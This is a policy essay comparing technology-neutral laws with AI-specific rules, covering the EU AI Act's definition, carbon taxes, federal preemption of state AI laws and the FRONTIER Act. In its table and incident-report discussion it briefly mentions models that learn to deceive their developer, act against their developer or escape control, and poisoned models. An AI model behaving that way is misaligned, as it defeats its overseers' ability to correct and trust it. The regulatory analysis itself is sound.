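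Guha and colleagues list eight federal agencies that already deal with AI, including those responsible for medical devices, housing, consumer finance, cars and investment advice. A new AI agency would have to coordinate with all of them or take over some of their powers. Guha and colleagues doubt this would go well, and quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson's comparison of presidents' reorganisations to fad diets.

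These agencies can sometimes change how a learned system works. In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a claim under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 that Facebook's advertising software showed housing ads to people based on characteristics such as race and sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to drop one targeting tool and build a system to reduce the differences in who saw the ads. The change to the software mattered more than the penalty, which was $115,054, the most that the act allowed.

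People who can do this work are hard to find. A housing lawyer may recognise a discriminatory result but be unable to tell whether a proposed fix would work. Fewer than 1% of people who completed a PhD in AI in 2022 went into government, according to Guha and colleagues. This shortage is a poor argument for moving every agency's powers into a new AI regulator, which would have to recruit from the same small group. It better supports creating a central team of specialists that existing agencies could consult, which Guha and colleagues also suggest.

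### Taxing carbon or taxing computing

Guha and colleagues use the term "regulatory mismatch" for a rule that is badly aimed at the harm it is meant to reduce. Training a large language model can release up to 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about the same as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Guha and colleagues see strong reasons to prefer a general carbon tax to a tax on AI computing, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data centre or a cement works.

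Suppose two data centres each use a million kilowatt-hours to train a model. One runs on coal power, which releases about 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the other on hydroelectric power, which releases very little. A tax on AI computing would charge them the same. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would charge the first about $50,000 and the second almost nothing, so the first would have a reason to change its power supply. The carbon tax would also apply to a coal-powered bitcoin mine.

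The carbon tax example convincingly shows that a general rule can target a problem better than an AI rule, but the United States has no national carbon tax. An AI rule may still be worth passing when the legislature won't pass a better general one. Illinois could have protected employees in every industry who report dangerous but legal conduct. It protected some employees of AI developers instead, and they are better off than if the state had waited.

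A general rule can also leave officials without the facts they need. Some general laws do require early warnings. American makers of consumer products must tell the government within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if it has hurt nobody. But an official reading reports about cots and toasters has no reason to request a model's version number or its training records. Guha and colleagues, who are sceptical of much AI regulation, still recommend reports of adverse events so that the government can learn about new risks. Requiring such reports is also a good answer to Hayek's point about knowledge, because legislators who know too little to write detailed safety rules can begin by making companies tell them more.

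A single statute for AI may also set goals that conflict. An auditor can't compare how software treats racial groups without knowing people's race, but privacy rules discourage organisations from collecting it. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which 21 of 25 federal agencies said data problems had impeded their attempts to measure unequal treatment. A law that simply required AI to be fair and private would leave each company to decide which goal to sacrifice.

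General measures can also fail when companies apply them to software. Guha and colleagues note that engineers often satisfy the four-fifths rule by removing any input closely related to race or sex. If that input is also the best predictor of performance, removing it makes the software less accurate and may not make it fairer.

### Spreadsheets, points tables and chatbots

An AI-specific rule needs a definition of AI, and a broad one will cover ordinary statistics. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it wanted the definition to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The draft covered any software built with a technique on its list, which included statistical approaches.

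Suppose that a shop manager has records of three former trainees. They scored 1, 2 and 3 on an entry test and later made 10, 14 and 24 sales a week. A spreadsheet can fit a straight line, y = a + bx, where x is the score and y is the number of sales:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(x − x̄)² = 14 ÷ 2 = 7

a = ȳ − bx̄ = 16 − 14 = 2

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The spreadsheet predicts that a new trainee will make 2 sales plus 7 more for each point on the test. Those two numbers come from data, so the spreadsheet is a learned system even by this reference's definition. But the manager can read them, and they can't contain an ability that nobody planned. The prediction is unjustified because it relies on only three trainees, and using too small a sample is an old mistake in statistics. A law intended for opaque models would only add paperwork here.

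The final AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It doesn't list specific techniques. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, the methods behind many simple scoring formulas. But an expert system that reasons from knowledge people have encoded can meet the definition. The definition therefore doesn't match the distinction between learned systems and written software, and a bank that uses logistic regression to score loans may need a lawyer to find out whether its system is covered.

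A narrow definition of AI makes a rule easier to avoid. A vendor might train a model to rank job applicants and find that a simple table of points gives nearly the same ranking, with three points for a degree and two for each year of experience. A programmer could then type the table into an ordinary program. It follows written instructions, so it could fall outside the definition, yet it rejects the same people as the model. A law could cover any rule derived from a model, but an inspector would have to find out where the table came from.

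A legal definition of AI may last longer than the duties attached to it. The EU's 2021 draft mostly sorted AI systems by intended use, so a program that ranked CVs would have faced stricter rules than a spam filter. That approach suits a predictive model built for one job, but ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later, had no single intended use. The EU kept its broad, technology-neutral definition of AI and added a separate set of duties for general-purpose models, some of which depend on the amount of computation used in training.

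New York's hiring law has a similar weakness. The audit it requires suits software that scores each applicant. If a recruiter instead asks a chatbot for a paragraph about each applicant and then decides whom to interview, there may be no score to audit, and the paragraph may change with the wording of the request. A law against discriminatory hiring covers both cases without amendment.

An outdated definition can sometimes be useful. In 2010 the law professor Paul Ohm argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws because they let the police use new methods that legislators have never debated. A law about a named technology eventually forces the legislature to reconsider it. AI rules gain this benefit only if the legislature actually does so, so a rule with a short-lived definition should have an expiry date or a compulsory review.

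### Federal limits on state AI laws

In the United States, the choice between general and AI-specific rules has also become a dispute about who may make them. Federal law can override state law, a power lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

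Trump then tried to act without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a group of government lawyers whose only task is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lost access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

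The administration has also used a general law to challenge AI-specific ones. The December order directed the FTC to explain when a state law that makes developers alter truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices, which applies regardless of technology. In July 2026 the FTC requested comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC responded that the FTC lacks the power to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one based mainly on notices, so the dispute produced no court ruling on whether the original was valid.

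The administration's case for general law is uneven. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the administration's March 2026 framework for legislation would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The framework would leave generally applicable child-protection laws alone. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that it also directs Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability. If that included ordinary product liability, AI developers would get an exemption that makers of household appliances don't have. Anyone who believes that AI needs no law of its own should object to such an exemption as much as to special burdens on AI.

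In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft that included federal licensing of safety auditors. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would have applied to laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happens once a model is in use.

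That boundary is hard to apply to California's training-data law, which concerns development but is meant to inform people who use the finished product. Trahan's office said the draft would override the law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful overall because its preemption was so sweeping.

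Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Under the text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reports. The bill doesn't define "new", so a court might have to decide whether California and Illinois could keep enforcing laws they had already passed. New York City's hiring law would probably survive because it applies to employers. Most of California's training-data law probably would too, because copyright and privacy aren't catastrophic risks.

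The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the ban on state rules as matched to the functions the federal law would take over, but the ban is broader than that for incident reports. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models, while the ban on state reporting rules covers incidents with any AI model. California therefore could not newly require a report when a smaller model breaks into another company, even though the bill doesn't treat that as a critical safety incident.

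On frontier models, however, the bill's definition is better than California's because it counts any loss of control and any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would cover near misses that California's law leaves out. A single national rule can improve the rules for most of the country and still prevent a state from going further.

The bill also turns the scholars' distinction into a legal test. States could keep passing "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. A law requiring any business whose software or staff entered someone else's computers to tell the owner should pass this test. A law covering any business that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations would fail, even if it never used the word "AI". The bill would therefore give states a reason to write technology-neutral rules wherever such rules would work.

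Trade groups still want uniform rules, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers one of them. Trahan moved the other way in November, when she proposed a federal floor that would preserve state laws that protected people more than the federal law and override those that protected them less. The new Democratic House will take up the question in January. A floor would keep stricter state audits, but somebody would have to decide which of two different rules protects people more. For instance, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's 15 days, but a law with the longer deadline and a broader definition of an incident might bring in more useful reports.

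### Four questions for choosing a rule

The comparison between the two kinds of rule can be written as a simple inequality. Let a be the share of a harm that comes from systems covered by an AI-specific rule, s the fraction of that share which the rule prevents, and g the fraction of the whole harm that a general rule prevents. The AI-specific rule prevents more harm if

a × s > g.

Suppose that covered software causes 20% of discriminatory rejections and that audits would prevent half of those, or 10% of the total. A general duty that prevented 15% of the total would do more, even though it was less effective against software. For a harm that comes almost entirely from learned systems, the share caused by covered software might be 90%. The same audits would then prevent 45% of the harm, three times as much as the general duty. These figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out what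 each rule costs, but it shows that lawmakers need to find out how much of a harm covered software causes and how much each rule would prevent.

The value of a depends on whether the harm has causes other than AI. Forgery, bias and theft have many, so a rule limited to AI can address only a small share of the harm. The value of g depends partly on whether an agency or court already has the power to act. If one does, more staff or a small amendment may achieve more than a new statute.

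The value of a rule written for AI depends on whether the remedy needs access to the model. A fraud victim can get her money back without anyone inspecting a model's parameters, but testing for a dangerous ability, or checking whether a behaviour has returned after retraining, involves running the model. A rule written for AI can require developers to provide that access, while a requirement written for all products might not mention it.

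Last, it matters how quickly the definition becomes outdated, because a falls as harmful systems move outside it. In the example with a = 0.9, suppose that a halves every two years. The AI-specific rule would prevent 45% of the harm at first, three times the general duty's 15%, but only 22.5% after two years and about 11% after four. It would need revision within four years to keep preventing more harm than the general duty.

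The table applies the first three questions to the seven cases. The last column also takes account of how long a definition might last.

| Rule | Does the harm have other causes? | Who already has power to act? | Does the remedy need the model? | What would work better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring audits | Yes, recruiters and paper tests | Courts and civil rights agencies | Not to compare selection rates | A general duty to publish selection rates |
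| Yearly safety audits | Yes for weapons; no for unplanned abilities | No agency with a duty to check models | Yes, to test whether a model is safe | An AI-specific rule with regular review |
| Incident reports | Yes for break-ins; no for a model that learned to deceive its developer | Prosecutors and breach regulators, mostly after harm | Yes, to find the cause and test for recurrence | A general duty to warn victims, plus an AI-specific report |
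| Labels and watermarks | Yes, forgers of every kind | Police, courts and communications regulators | Yes for text marks; no for signed photographs | General laws on harmful fakes, with AI marks as a supplement |
| Training-data records | Yes for copying and privacy; no for poisoned models | Courts and privacy regulators | Yes, to trace a learned fault | General law for rights, and a confidential AI-specific safety record |
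| Pre-release review | Yes for weapons and hacking; no for a model that acts against its developer | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Yes | DNA screening and software repair, plus an AI-specific power to examine models |
| Liability | Yes, all dangerous products | Courts | Sometimes, to prove a defect | General liability, with a duty to preserve the model |

Few of the cases call for only an AI-specific rule or only a general one, because the harm, the trigger and the remedy can each call for a different kind. In liability law, for example, someone harmed by a chatbot can bring the same claim as someone harmed by a kettle, even if a duty to preserve evidence applies only to the chatbot. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration has used a general law on medical devices to approve future changes to devices that use machine learning. AI-specific guidance under a general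 law is also easier to replace than a statute.

### Cases that fit badly

Hiring audits are a harder case than they appear in the table. A legal power does little if officials don't use it, and the federal government has turned against disparate-impact enforcement. New York City's law at least produces a few figures. Before relying on existing law, a legislature should find out how often anyone enforces it, because a general law that has gone unused for years may have a g close to zero.

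In June, by contrast, the government restricted Anthropic's models under an existing power, export controls. These controls are old and broad, and they let officials act within days, but the public received no standard for the decision and no written reasons. For imminent catastrophic risks, the FRONTIER Act would replace export controls with a power written for AI. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. A first order would lapse within 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, and the government would have to publish any final order, with redactions.

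This AI-specific power would restrain the government more than the general one does. It would also suit the technology better, because an order could automatically cover fine-tuned copies of a model and later models trained largely on its output. But a developer generally couldn't challenge a first order in court until a final one replaced it, and officials might avoid the procedure altogether by claiming to act for some other reason. Even so, the June episode shows that a regulator's existing power may be broad enough to cover AI and still be the wrong one to use.

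For sexual deepfakes, the answers to the first three questions all support a technology-neutral law such as the Take It Down Act. People made these images before generative AI, criminal law already covers many of them, and a victim can have an image removed without anyone examining a model. Yet the EU's ban on AI systems made to produce sexual deepfakes may prevent more harm, because it acts on a few providers instead of millions of users.

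The questions cover what causes a harm and who can respond, but not where the harm is easiest to stop. For sexual images, that is often at the AI provider. For a virus built from ordered DNA, it is probably at the supplier, even when a chatbot wrote the plan. An AI-specific rule can therefore be worth having for a very old harm if most offenders depend on a few AI companies, but it will lose much of its value once they can run an equally good model on their own computers.
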